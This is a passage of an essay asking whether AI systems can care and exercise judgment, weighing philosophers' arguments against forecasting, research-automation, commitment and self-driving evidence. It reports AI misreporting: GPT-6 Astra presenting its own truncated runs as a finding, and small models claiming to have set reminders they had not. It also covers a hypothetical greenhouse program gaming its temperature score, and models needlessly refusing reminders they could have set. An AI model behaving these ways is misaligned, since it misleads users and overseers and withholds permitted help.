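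On this reading, a machine wouldn't have to be mortal to care, but it would need a way of life it could lose. An article in Epoché Magazine objects that programs are always "born yesterday". According to the article, the software behind some early chatbots could keep only about 3,000 words of a conversation, while GPT-4, in 2023, could keep about 24,000. A longer memory would let a system carry on a project for months. But memory alone wouldn't give it a project that could fail, just as a library preserves a great deal without having one.

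### Goals that organise behaviour

*Do ogregores give a damn?* sets a much lower bar. By its definition, anything that acts on the world to achieve some states and avoid others gives a damn, whatever it feels. The post relies on behaviour because we can't be sure of anyone's feelings but our own. Social institutions, which it calls "ogregores", can meet this definition. For example, a company that cuts costs and fights off a takeover is acting to survive, so its existence matters to it. The post adds that some AIs may soon qualify.

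The definition includes thermostats, which act to keep a room at 20 degrees. We could exclude them by requiring that a system keep its goals across many situations and try another method when one fails. Companies and some AI agents would still qualify.

Companies are a problem for the account, though. Suppose a company closes, but all its staff find better jobs and its investors and customers get their money back. It is hard to say who is worse off. If nobody is, the company's goal of surviving doesn't seem to have been a stake *for the company*. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?*, a critique of Haugeland, draws a similar distinction, arguing that a system could simulate personal involvement in events without having any. It also argues that a system might understand such involvement without even simulating it. If so, a machine might not need to care in order to understand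 people who do.

Frankish thinks an LLM's only goal is to play what he calls the chat game, by producing replies that are suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. In the same sense, a chess computer wants only to play chess. He credits people with many more desires because what they say fits with a vast range of other things they do. For example, a man who asks when the chemist closes may then look at his watch and put on his coat.

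Frankish was writing about chatbots that only produced text. AI agents can now search for a product, order it and chase a late delivery, so they have the beginnings of such a web. Someone applying his method might now credit an agent with wanting the parcel to arrive, not just wanting to say suitable things about parcels. His point about needs would still apply, since the agent has no use for the parcel.

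### Why a score is not a stake

Developers often speak of "rewarding" a model, which makes it sound as if training gives the model something to want. The arithmetic doesn't support this. While a language model is learning to predict text, the training program measures each error as a *loss*:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. For each weight, the training program works out the slope, which is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

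new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the weight is 0.80, the step size 0.01 and the slope 2, the new weight is 0.78. The model doesn't normally receive the loss as an input. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the training program uses a score called the reward to make high-scoring actions more probable. Like the loss, the reward normally goes to the program that changes the weights.

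A gardener who saves seed only from her sweetest tomatoes does something similar. After twenty summers her tomatoes will be sweeter, but sweetness was never a reward to any tomato.

Yet natural selection also works by keeping some variants and losing others, and it produced animals that want things. Foxes care about catching rabbits, though presumably not about how many descendants they will have. Training could likewise produce a system that has stakes, even though a training score isn't itself a stake. Epoché Magazine expresses the hope that artificial selection will eventually produce computers that give a damn. But developers can select only for what they can observe, so they may end up with models that are very good at seeming to care.

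To care about something, a machine would need more than a score to maximise. Suppose developers train a program to run a greenhouse and give it a point for every hour that the thermometer reads between 18 and 24 degrees. The program might learn to blow warm air at the thermometer while the tomatoes at the far end freeze. It would then be controlling the reading rather than protecting the plants. To care about the tomatoes, it would at least have to treat the reading as evidence about them, and look for other evidence if the leaves drooped when the thermometer read 20.

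It would also have to do this after training, when it is no longer being scored. Its failures would need to have consequences that it had to deal with, such as a dead row of plants and a plan that no longer works. None of this seems beyond engineers. Smith's requirement that the difference between right and wrong should matter *to* the system is harder to specify. Frankish would ask what need the tomatoes could meet for the program.

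Lemelin would reject the search for a missing ingredient, because he thinks caring transforms all of a thinker's other abilities. On his view, attaching a module that made a finished language model seek electricity wouldn't make the model care, because its other abilities would stay the same. This is a reasonable warning about that design, but it doesn't show that a system couldn't develop its abilities and concerns together, as children do.

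### Software with human stakes

*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* argues that the stakes "sit entirely outside the architecture" in current AI systems, and tries to build them in. It proposes a programming language called Varela, in which the software holds a description of its own rules and sends back any neural network proposal that breaks those rules. The paper calls the result "autopoietic" and "metabolic".

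These terms come from biology, but the software doesn't have to keep itself alive, and the people who depend on it are still the ones with something at stake. On this account, the system has stakes only because it includes those people. In that sense, a pocket calculator and a worried accountant together also have judgment, but only because the accountant has it.

A second problem would remain even if the software did have something to lose. The paper contrasts older models, which describe things outside the software, with its own world model, which "is the software itself". Suppose a ferry company's booking system allows 120 passengers, and a boat with 80 seats replaces the usual one. If nobody updates the limit, the system will check the hundredth booking against its rules and accept it. Like Smith's 3-Lisp, the software can find faults in its own records, but those records don't show that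 the boat has changed. The work is presented as a vision paper, and the evaluation of its language isn't finished.

### A game of what is missing

Cappelen and Dever think that arguments against machine minds too often follow a pattern they call the Game of Lacks. A critic names something that LLMs lack, such as a body or interests of their own, claims that some mental ability requires it, and concludes that LLMs don't have that ability. Cappelen and Dever defend the "whole hog" view that ChatGPT is a complete thinker and speaker with beliefs and desires.

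Their standard replies to the critic are that the LLM has the supposedly missing thing in an unfamiliar form, or that thinking doesn't require it. To test whether it is required, they ask whether the condition would also exclude some people, since people vary enormously and still think and talk. This test counts against the social account, because the shunned villager still thinks, and against any version of the finite-life account that requires people to think about death. It is less useful against the living-body account, because every human being has a living body. But every thinker we know of also comes from Earth, and that hardly makes coming from Earth a condition of thinking. Defenders of the living-body account therefore still have to show that a living body is necessary for thinking, and not just common to all known thinkers.

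Cappelen and Dever also like to reverse the critic's argument. Suppose detectives have a signed confession to a shooting, and a sceptic objects that the suspect doesn't own a gun. If the sceptic's only evidence is that most people in the area don't own one, the detectives should conclude that this suspect does. In the same way, if we can see that ChatGPT answers questions, and answering questions requires understanding, we should conclude that it understands.

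This argument works only if the evidence for its starting point is stronger than the critic's evidence that something is missing. That may be true when the starting point is that ChatGPT answers questions. An argument about caring would have to start from the claim that ChatGPT *wants* to answer them, which the critic doubts. Cappelen and Dever report that when they asked Claude what it wanted, it listed several things, including correcting its own mistakes. But LaMDA also said it was afraid, and a model that has learned from human writing could produce either answer without wanting or fearing anything.

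Some argue that because ChatGPT has a lasting goal of being helpful, its "life" would go less well if someone trained it on misinformation. Critics object that failure changes nothing for the model. Proponents reply that people's lives can go worse even after their deaths, when their projects fail. If a botanist's heirs throw away her seed collection after she dies, that may be bad for her, but the reason is that she cared about the seeds while she was alive. The example therefore doesn't show that failure can be bad for something that has never cared.

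Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they deny that a goal has to be self-chosen to be real. Parents may choose the violin for a six-year-old girl, and by sixteen, playing it may have become her own goal. We can tell because she practises hard passages when nobody is listening and fixes wrong notes that an audience would have missed. The same could be true of goals that a model gets from training in values. If an AI system kept checking its work like this when no instruction required it and no score depended on it, it would be doing most of what Haugeland asked of a scientist. A critic who objects that the wrong note annoys the girl, while nothing annoys the system, would have to explain what annoyance contributes to hearing the note and correcting it.

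## Do today's AI systems show judgment in what they do?

Companies and users already credit AI systems with judgment. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* advertises unmatched speed, accuracy and judgment in demanding professional work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his newsletter's readers. He saw judgment and playfulness in the video it produced.

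They use "judgment" roughly as an employer does, to mean doing something sensible without detailed instructions. Smith also required that being wrong should matter to the system. It is easier to observe what a system does than whether anything matters to it, so it isn't obvious that any test result could settle the dispute.

### Could any behaviour count?

Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to put words together in a way that suits any circumstances, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). He thought a machine might produce particular words when prodded in a particular way, but that no machine could respond to the endless variety of situations that people can. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which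 is which. He didn't claim that winning would prove the machine was thinking.

LLMs can now keep up such exchanges, and Freire and colleagues think this has made conversation a poor guide. They compare reading a mind into fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. In the 1960s, people read a mind into ELIZA, a simple chatbot. Cappelen and Dever respond that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with an LLM. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

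It might, but this can't be a reason to ignore all behaviour, because behaviour is also how we find out whether a new colleague has judgment. What matters is how much more likely the behaviour is if the system has judgment than if it doesn't:

strength of evidence = probability of the behaviour with judgment / probability of the behaviour without it

A fluent paragraph about the importance of checking one's work has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since a model that has learned from many such paragraphs could write one whether or not it has judgment. Suppose an agent reopens a finished report without being asked, because one total looks too high. If 30% of systems with judgment would do this and only 3% of systems without it would, the likelihood ratio is 10, and seeing this behavior should make us a good deal more confident that the agent has judgment.

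Someone could defend Smith by insisting that clever enough reckoning would produce exactly the same behaviour as judgment. Any behaviour would then be equally likely with or without judgment, so the ratio would always be 1. AI's successes would not count against his theory, but its failures would no longer support it either. Mitchell's complaint that LLMs are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, for example, would have no bearing on whether they have judgment.

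Smith's definition of judgment is better split into two parts. The first, deferring to the world and suiting the situation, should affect what a system does, especially where nobody has told it what to look for. The second, that errors matter to the system, may not, depending on which account of caring is right. So behaviour can be good evidence about the first part even if it is weak evidence about the second.

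### Proofs and forecasts

In November 2026 a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the system had the proof by the third day of a run. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer look-ups of its data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who had proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

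OpenAI's models produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it by mid-November.

Nobody had found these proofs before, so the systems can't simply have copied them. They can't have tried every possibility either. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, far too many for any computer to try. The systems must have had some way of telling promising approaches from unpromising ones, an ability that mathematicians call judgment in their colleagues.

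But a system gets a lot of help in mathematics. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean is about as pure a case of reckoning as there is, since it applies rules to marks as the farmer's adding table does. A system that uses Lean can find out at once whether a step holds, so it rarely has to judge for itself whether its reasoning is sound. But Lean can't establish that the formal statement means what physicists intended. If somebody had defined a term slightly wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem, and it would take someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to be about to notice.

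Forecasters get no such help, because the events they predict haven't happened yet. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Questions in these contests ask, for example, how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so on a yes-or-no question:

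professionals' lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by an average of about 20 points, the lead they would get by giving 61% to what happened when the bots gave 50%. Their lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, which is equivalent to 50.13% against 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The best people are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bot team was also made up of the best ten of 274 bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

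de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and that they reason through a question much as a skilled forecaster does. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but Wilson's numbers support him.

Forecasting is better evidence of judgment than the proofs are. To predict Tesla's deliveries, a forecaster has to decide which of thousands of facts are relevant and how far to trust each one, and GOFAI failed at deciding what was relevant. A forecaster also has to allow that their own opinion may be wrong, because the scoring penalizes overconfidence severely.

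But some forecasting scores are less impressive than they look. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie with some of the best human forecasters on another test. On some of the test's questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reply, counted 442 forecasters who had done worse than the price they were given, and found none that had reliably beaten it. A program that copied the price would therefore have scored very well without weighing anything. The human superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either, and trusting a well-informed market is often wise. But a tie between two forecasters who both stay close to the price is weak evidence of how either of them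 thinks.

### A researcher's working day

A forecasting bot answers a question that somebody else has chosen and made precise, but most jobs are less clearly defined. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in October 2026 in which the research group Epoch AI tried to hand its own work to AI. Six models each received 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, along with a workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

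*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that weren't clearly defined. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart in Epoch's style, it had plenty of examples to follow but still included so much that the chart was hard to read.

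GPT-6 Astra made a more revealing mistake when it had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is as if the chemistry student had found her flask 0.8 grams lighter and concluded that reactions destroy matter. Haugeland's scientists ask whether they ran the experiment correctly before they conclude anything about the world, and Astra apparently didn't. Still, new research assistants also make this sort of mistake.

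Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so benchmarks don't capture everything Epoch's graders were looking for. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a partiality that Smith's ideal of dispassionate thought rules out.

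These tests may make AI look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If testers remove the tasks that models can already do, the remaining tasks will always be hard for them.

A test of invention supports the same conclusion as the office tasks, however. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents had to discover a new way of training models. The researchers compared the agents' results with a technique from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, though Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

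### Telling a good idea from a bad one

Choosing what to work on is a large part of a researcher's judgment, and a program like Lean can't check that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' preferences with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the paper estimates that a human would agree on 77%.

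Even the 60% is weak evidence of ability. It amounts to about 55 pairs out of 92, and someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It was also the highest score among several models, which makes it more likely to be lucky. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score slightly below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad ideas, since tossing coins would also give a score below 50% about half the time.

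The labels record the experts' opinions rather than how the projects turned out, and the estimate for humans implies that people disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs. An unusual model might disagree because it had better judgment than the experts, but it would then have to be right surprisingly often about which projects worked, and these scores provide no evidence that any model is.

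In the same year that AI systems proved theorems specialists had failed to prove, they did little better than guessing when asked which of two research plans was more worthwhile. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs that a checker has accepted or rejected, but they have no comparable supply of reliably rated research plans, because it may take years to find out whether a plan was good.

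### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

Judgment also includes knowing one's own situation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and it answers that it will. If the chatbot runs only when she writes to it, no reminder will come. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises like this, which nothing in a system's tools or software can carry out.

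One study tested four small models that anyone can download on 293 requests for reminders, return calls and other later actions, written or collected for the test. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of the failures were empty promises. In the rest, which made up 8.7% of all replies, the model claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder.

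Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. They told the models when they could act, gave them explicit instructions about what to promise, or used a second program to catch bad replies and had the model rewrite them. They also repeated the tests with a scheduling tool that let the models set real reminders.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
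|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts about when it runs | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Catching and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Just telling the models the facts nearly halved the failures when they had no tools, so ignorance explains many of them, and a promise made in ignorance can be made in good faith. But a quarter of the replies still failed after the models had the facts, and those failures are harder to excuse. Instructions reduced failures much more, but they also made the models refuse to set reminders they could have set.

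A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies when it had no tools, usually explaining that it couldn't do what the user wanted. With a scheduler, it often asked for a missing detail before acting, and in 5,860 replies it never claimed to have done something it hadn't. It also graded all the replies, including its own, so its score may be too favourable. The figures for the small models are uncertain too, because the grading was stricter than that of human annotators. If we count every such disagreement in the small models' favour, they still failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

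Tang and colleagues use "commitment" to mean something one party owes another, not Haugeland's refusal to tolerate error. A model can avoid empty promises without caring whether the user pays her rent. But to avoid them reliably, it has to take account of what it is and what will happen to it when the conversation ends. Smith thought a system needed some such view of itself before it could have judgment, and the stronger model seems to have a useful one here.

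### Training a model to use its judgment

Developers have begun to aim at judgment directly. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company removed much of its detailed advice on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It kept firm boundaries and human oversight, and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

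The change fits Smith's point that instructions can't replace good sense. But it only shows what OpenAI wants, and listing care as a value in a document doesn't make a model care. We need to know how this kind of training affects behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then measured how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

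Advising somebody else about a dilemma is quite different from facing one, so the model must have learned something fairly general. A learner driver who has practised only the roads on the examiner's route may pass the test and still be dangerous in the next town, but one who knows why drivers slow down near a school will slow down near a playground too. However, the model may have picked up a general manner more than an understanding of the reasons, since a model that had become more cautious about everything would also misbehave less.

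Training doesn't usually transfer this way. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the result from Kutasov and colleagues, who found a method that carried over in their tests, because Lindsey was describing what commonly happens. But a person whose honesty depended on the kind of conversation they were having would not seem to have much judgment, even if they did well in one kind.

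### Reasoning about right and wrong, or repeating it

A model can give excellent moral advice either because it has worked out what matters in the case or because it has learned what people usually say about similar cases. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the "facsimile problem", as Freire and colleagues explain. When a person gives a series of good answers, we usually infer that they have the understanding to produce them. That inference is less safe for a system that has learned from an enormous number of people's answers.

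Unfamiliar cases help test whether a system shows judgment. Suppose a woman pays her brother to lose a game of chess to their father on his birthday. The father has dementia and used to be the best player in the family. Most people would think the arrangement kind, or at worst a little silly, even though it resembles the match-fixing that people condemn. They would judge it differently if the game were the final of a club tournament and a win would give the father a prize that should have gone to someone else. Playing draughts instead of chess shouldn't change their judgment. A system that had only matched the story to familiar ones would tend to condemn every version, or would let irrelevant details sway it.

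A system that got such variations right in many cases nobody had written about would be doing more than repeating. It would still have learned what matters from people, as children do. The remaining doubt is whether it holds any view of its own. Haas and colleagues also point out that LLMs can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. A model might tell the daughter that kindness justifies the deception and tell the brother, when he asks in a more troubled tone, that honesty forbids it.

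People are inconsistent in this way too, but we expect someone with judgment to see a problem when both answers are in front of them. They may decide that one was wrong, or find a difference between the cases that justifies both, but they won't simply apologise and agree with whoever spoke last. Their response resembles the chess player's insistence that her bishop can't have been on both a light and a dark square. Showing a model both of its answers would make a good test, because it would reveal whether the model treats them as conflicting, not just whether each sounds wise.

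Passing would show moral competence and not moral concern. The poisoner and the blackmailer might pass as well.

### Weak judgment or none?

To tell weak judgment from absent judgment, we need to test a system on both easy and hard cases that it can't have memorised. Similarly, an optician who suspects that a patient has memorised the eye chart can put up a different one. A patient with weak sight will read the large letters and miss the small ones, whereas a patient who can't see at all will fail from the top line down.

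Forecasting comes closest to this, because every season brings new questions whose answers nobody could have memorised. The best bots have nearly matched professionals on these questions, which is hard to explain if they can't weigh evidence about the world. This is judgment, though of a limited kind, because other people choose the questions. The transfer that Kutasov and colleagues found is weaker evidence of the same sort, because it comes from one test on older models.

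The TASTE scores don't show whether a model that agrees with experts about half the time has no sense of which research is worthwhile, or a slight one that fails on close calls. Testers could find out by adding pairs in which one proposal is plainly hopeless. A model that got those right and the close calls wrong would have weak judgment.

The small models' improvement when they were reminded of the facts is also inconclusive. It suggests that they could take their situation into account, but a sentence telling a model what it can't do might also just prompt it to sound more cautious. When a scheduler was available and the right response was often to use it, stating the facts made almost no difference.

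A useful follow-up to Astra's experiment would be to show the model its own output limit, point to the runs that had returned nothing, and ask what they meant. If it withdrew its finding, it would resemble the models in Anthropic's security exercises, which recognised evidence much better when they saw it apart from the task. That would be weak judgment, because someone else had to notice the problem first. A system with stronger judgment would have questioned the missing answers without being prompted.

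## Which decisions need judgment, and should machines make them?

*On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes two fears about AI from Smith's 2019 book. He was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment. He was also terrified that people, "unduly impressed by reckoning prowess", would come to expect only reckoning from one another.

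A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's talk says the first fear is already coming true. Law firms have filed documents citing cases that an AI system invented and no attorney checked. The second fear is harder to observe. Suppose a hospital manager sees software summarise a consultation in four seconds and starts rating doctors by how many summaries they complete. A doctor who wants a good rating will stop asking questions whose answers don't fit in the summary, so her job will involve less judgment even though nobody has replaced her.

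Smith wanted a map of which kinds of work require which capacities, so that people could divide the work sensibly. He didn't draw one.

### The judge and the therapist

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had given a similar warning in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was more disturbed by psychiatrists who suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour.

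The book contains two separate arguments. One is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument is close to Smith's first fear, and would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. The other is that computers should not make certain decisions even if they can. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept.

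Suppose a mother loses custody of her son, and a program would have reached the same decision as the judge. The judge has listened to her, can be made to give reasons, and lives under the same law as she does. She may reasonably think she was owed a hearing by someone like that, and even a more accurate program wouldn't provide one.

But this argument covers fewer decisions than Weizenbaum supposed. A man with a suspicious mole mainly wants the right diagnosis. A patient who has waited six months for a therapist may prefer a helpful program to a person she can't get. If the program in the custody court made fewer mistakes than the judge, keeping the judge would leave some children in the wrong home. Anyone who accepts Weizenbaum's second argument has to say how many such mistakes they would accept to keep a human hearing.

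### When a sum beats an expert

Calculation could be enough for many decisions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of the studies.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, although we might expect a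 person with judgment to be good at talking to people.

The formulas can be simple. An employer could score each applicant out of ten on past work, a skills test and references, then add up the scores. A big advantage of this method is consistency, since the same scores always give the same total. Experts often disagree with their own earlier verdicts on the same case, and a vivid detail can make them overlook the rest.

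*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applies machine learning to one of the decisions that Weizenbaum wanted to keep for judges. New York judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and the law required them to consider the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court. In a simulation based on past cases, using a program that ranked defendants by this risk could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These are estimates, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, but even half the effect would keep many people out of jail.

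This is a serious problem for Smith and Weizenbaum, because a judge may care deeply about defendants and still jail the wrong ones. Smith's ideal seems to favour the formula. Someone committed to getting things right should defer to the world when the evidence shows that their own judgment is poor. A doctor who ignored a more accurate formula because she trusted her instincts would be showing less judgment than one who used it.

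### The professor's broken leg

Formulas depend on human choices that the comparisons can hide. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan remarked in 1974 that the whole trick is to decide which variables to look at and then to know how to add. Adding is reckoning in Hobbes's sense, and choosing the variables is part of what Smith called registration. The New York program counts a defendant who fled the state and one whose bus broke down as the same kind of failure. It also cannot determine how many missed hearings would justify jailing someone who may be innocent.

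Meehl also saw that a formula can leave out a decisive fact. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula would still give 90% because it doesn't account for broken legs, but no sensible person would keep that estimate.

Letting a person overrule the machine doesn't guarantee that anyone is exercising judgment, because the person also has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. People who can overrule a formula tend to do it too often, treating ordinary cases as exceptions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when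 the AI was better.

### Cars that don't care where they are going

Smith thought that driving safely in a city required judgment, including an awareness that one's picture of the street might be wrong. The reviewer in the London Review of Books suspected that careful engineering might be enough, even if the car didn't really know what it was doing.

So far the evidence favors the reviewer. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 statement that its taxis had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

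Those are the company's own numbers, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that the cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three even in the 270 million miles behind Waymo's figure.

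Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

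A human driver would normally understand patrol cars across the road as an order to stop, but the Waymo behaved as if they were an obstacle. Whatever was happening in its software, this looks like the kind of error Smith had in mind, a failure to register the situation rather than to steer. It doesn't appear in the crash statistics, because nobody crashed. When one person misreads a road closure, the next driver may still get it right, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several can make the same mistake in the same place. One good correction can also reach the whole fleet, while human drivers each have to learn about road closures separately.

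These incidents don't outweigh hundreds of avoided injury crashes. Someone who cares about pedestrians should probably want the cars on city streets, even though the cars don't care about pedestrians. The same person could want them off the freeways until they can recognise a closure. California's order has roughly that effect, and regulators issued it without having to settle whether a car can have judgment.

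Smith therefore seems to have been wrong that the driver needs judgment, at least for most city driving. But people still needed judgment to decide which roads the cars could use and what would count as safe enough, and then to notice that the crash figures left something out.

### What people may lose

A system that makes better decisions could still be bad for the people who stop making them. In 1987, Terry Winograd said that AI techniques are "to the mind what bureaucracy is to human social interaction" (quoted in Boston Review, 2024). In *Machines of Caring Grace* (2024), he describes an official who says he understands your concern, but the rules are the rules. Winograd argues that such systems exclude subjective judgment on purpose, even when a decision will determine someone's life. In his view, adding playfulness or intelligence wouldn't help, because care isn't a kind of intelligence.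 He wants computers to support people's dealings with one another rather than replace those dealings.

However, there are good reasons to keep some kinds of care out of official decisions. An official who doesn't care who you are can't favour his cousin or punish you for an old quarrel. Poor or unpopular applicants can often expect better treatment from a rule than from an official's discretion. Winograd's complaint is strongest where the rule doesn't fit the case and nobody is free to notice.

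B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley and the Topos Institute, extends the worry from officials to everybody. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people would lose something more basic than knowledge, namely their capacity to care. He doesn't mean affection. He means a set of skills that weaken without practice:

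- being struck by something that matters, before calculating its use
- putting a vague concern into words that others can share
- committing oneself without a guarantee of success
- making requests and promises with other people, and repairing them when they fail.

In a damp block of flats without AI, a tenant might notice that the children on her landing all cough. She talks to the neighbours until their vague sense that something is wrong becomes a specific complaint about ventilation. They risk annoying the landlord, share out the work, and argue when someone misses a meeting. An AI agent could spot the pattern in their messages, write the complaint, recommend the safest course and send everyone their tasks. The damp might be gone by spring, but the tenants would have had less practice at acting together, and might be less able to do so when the agent served the landlord instead.

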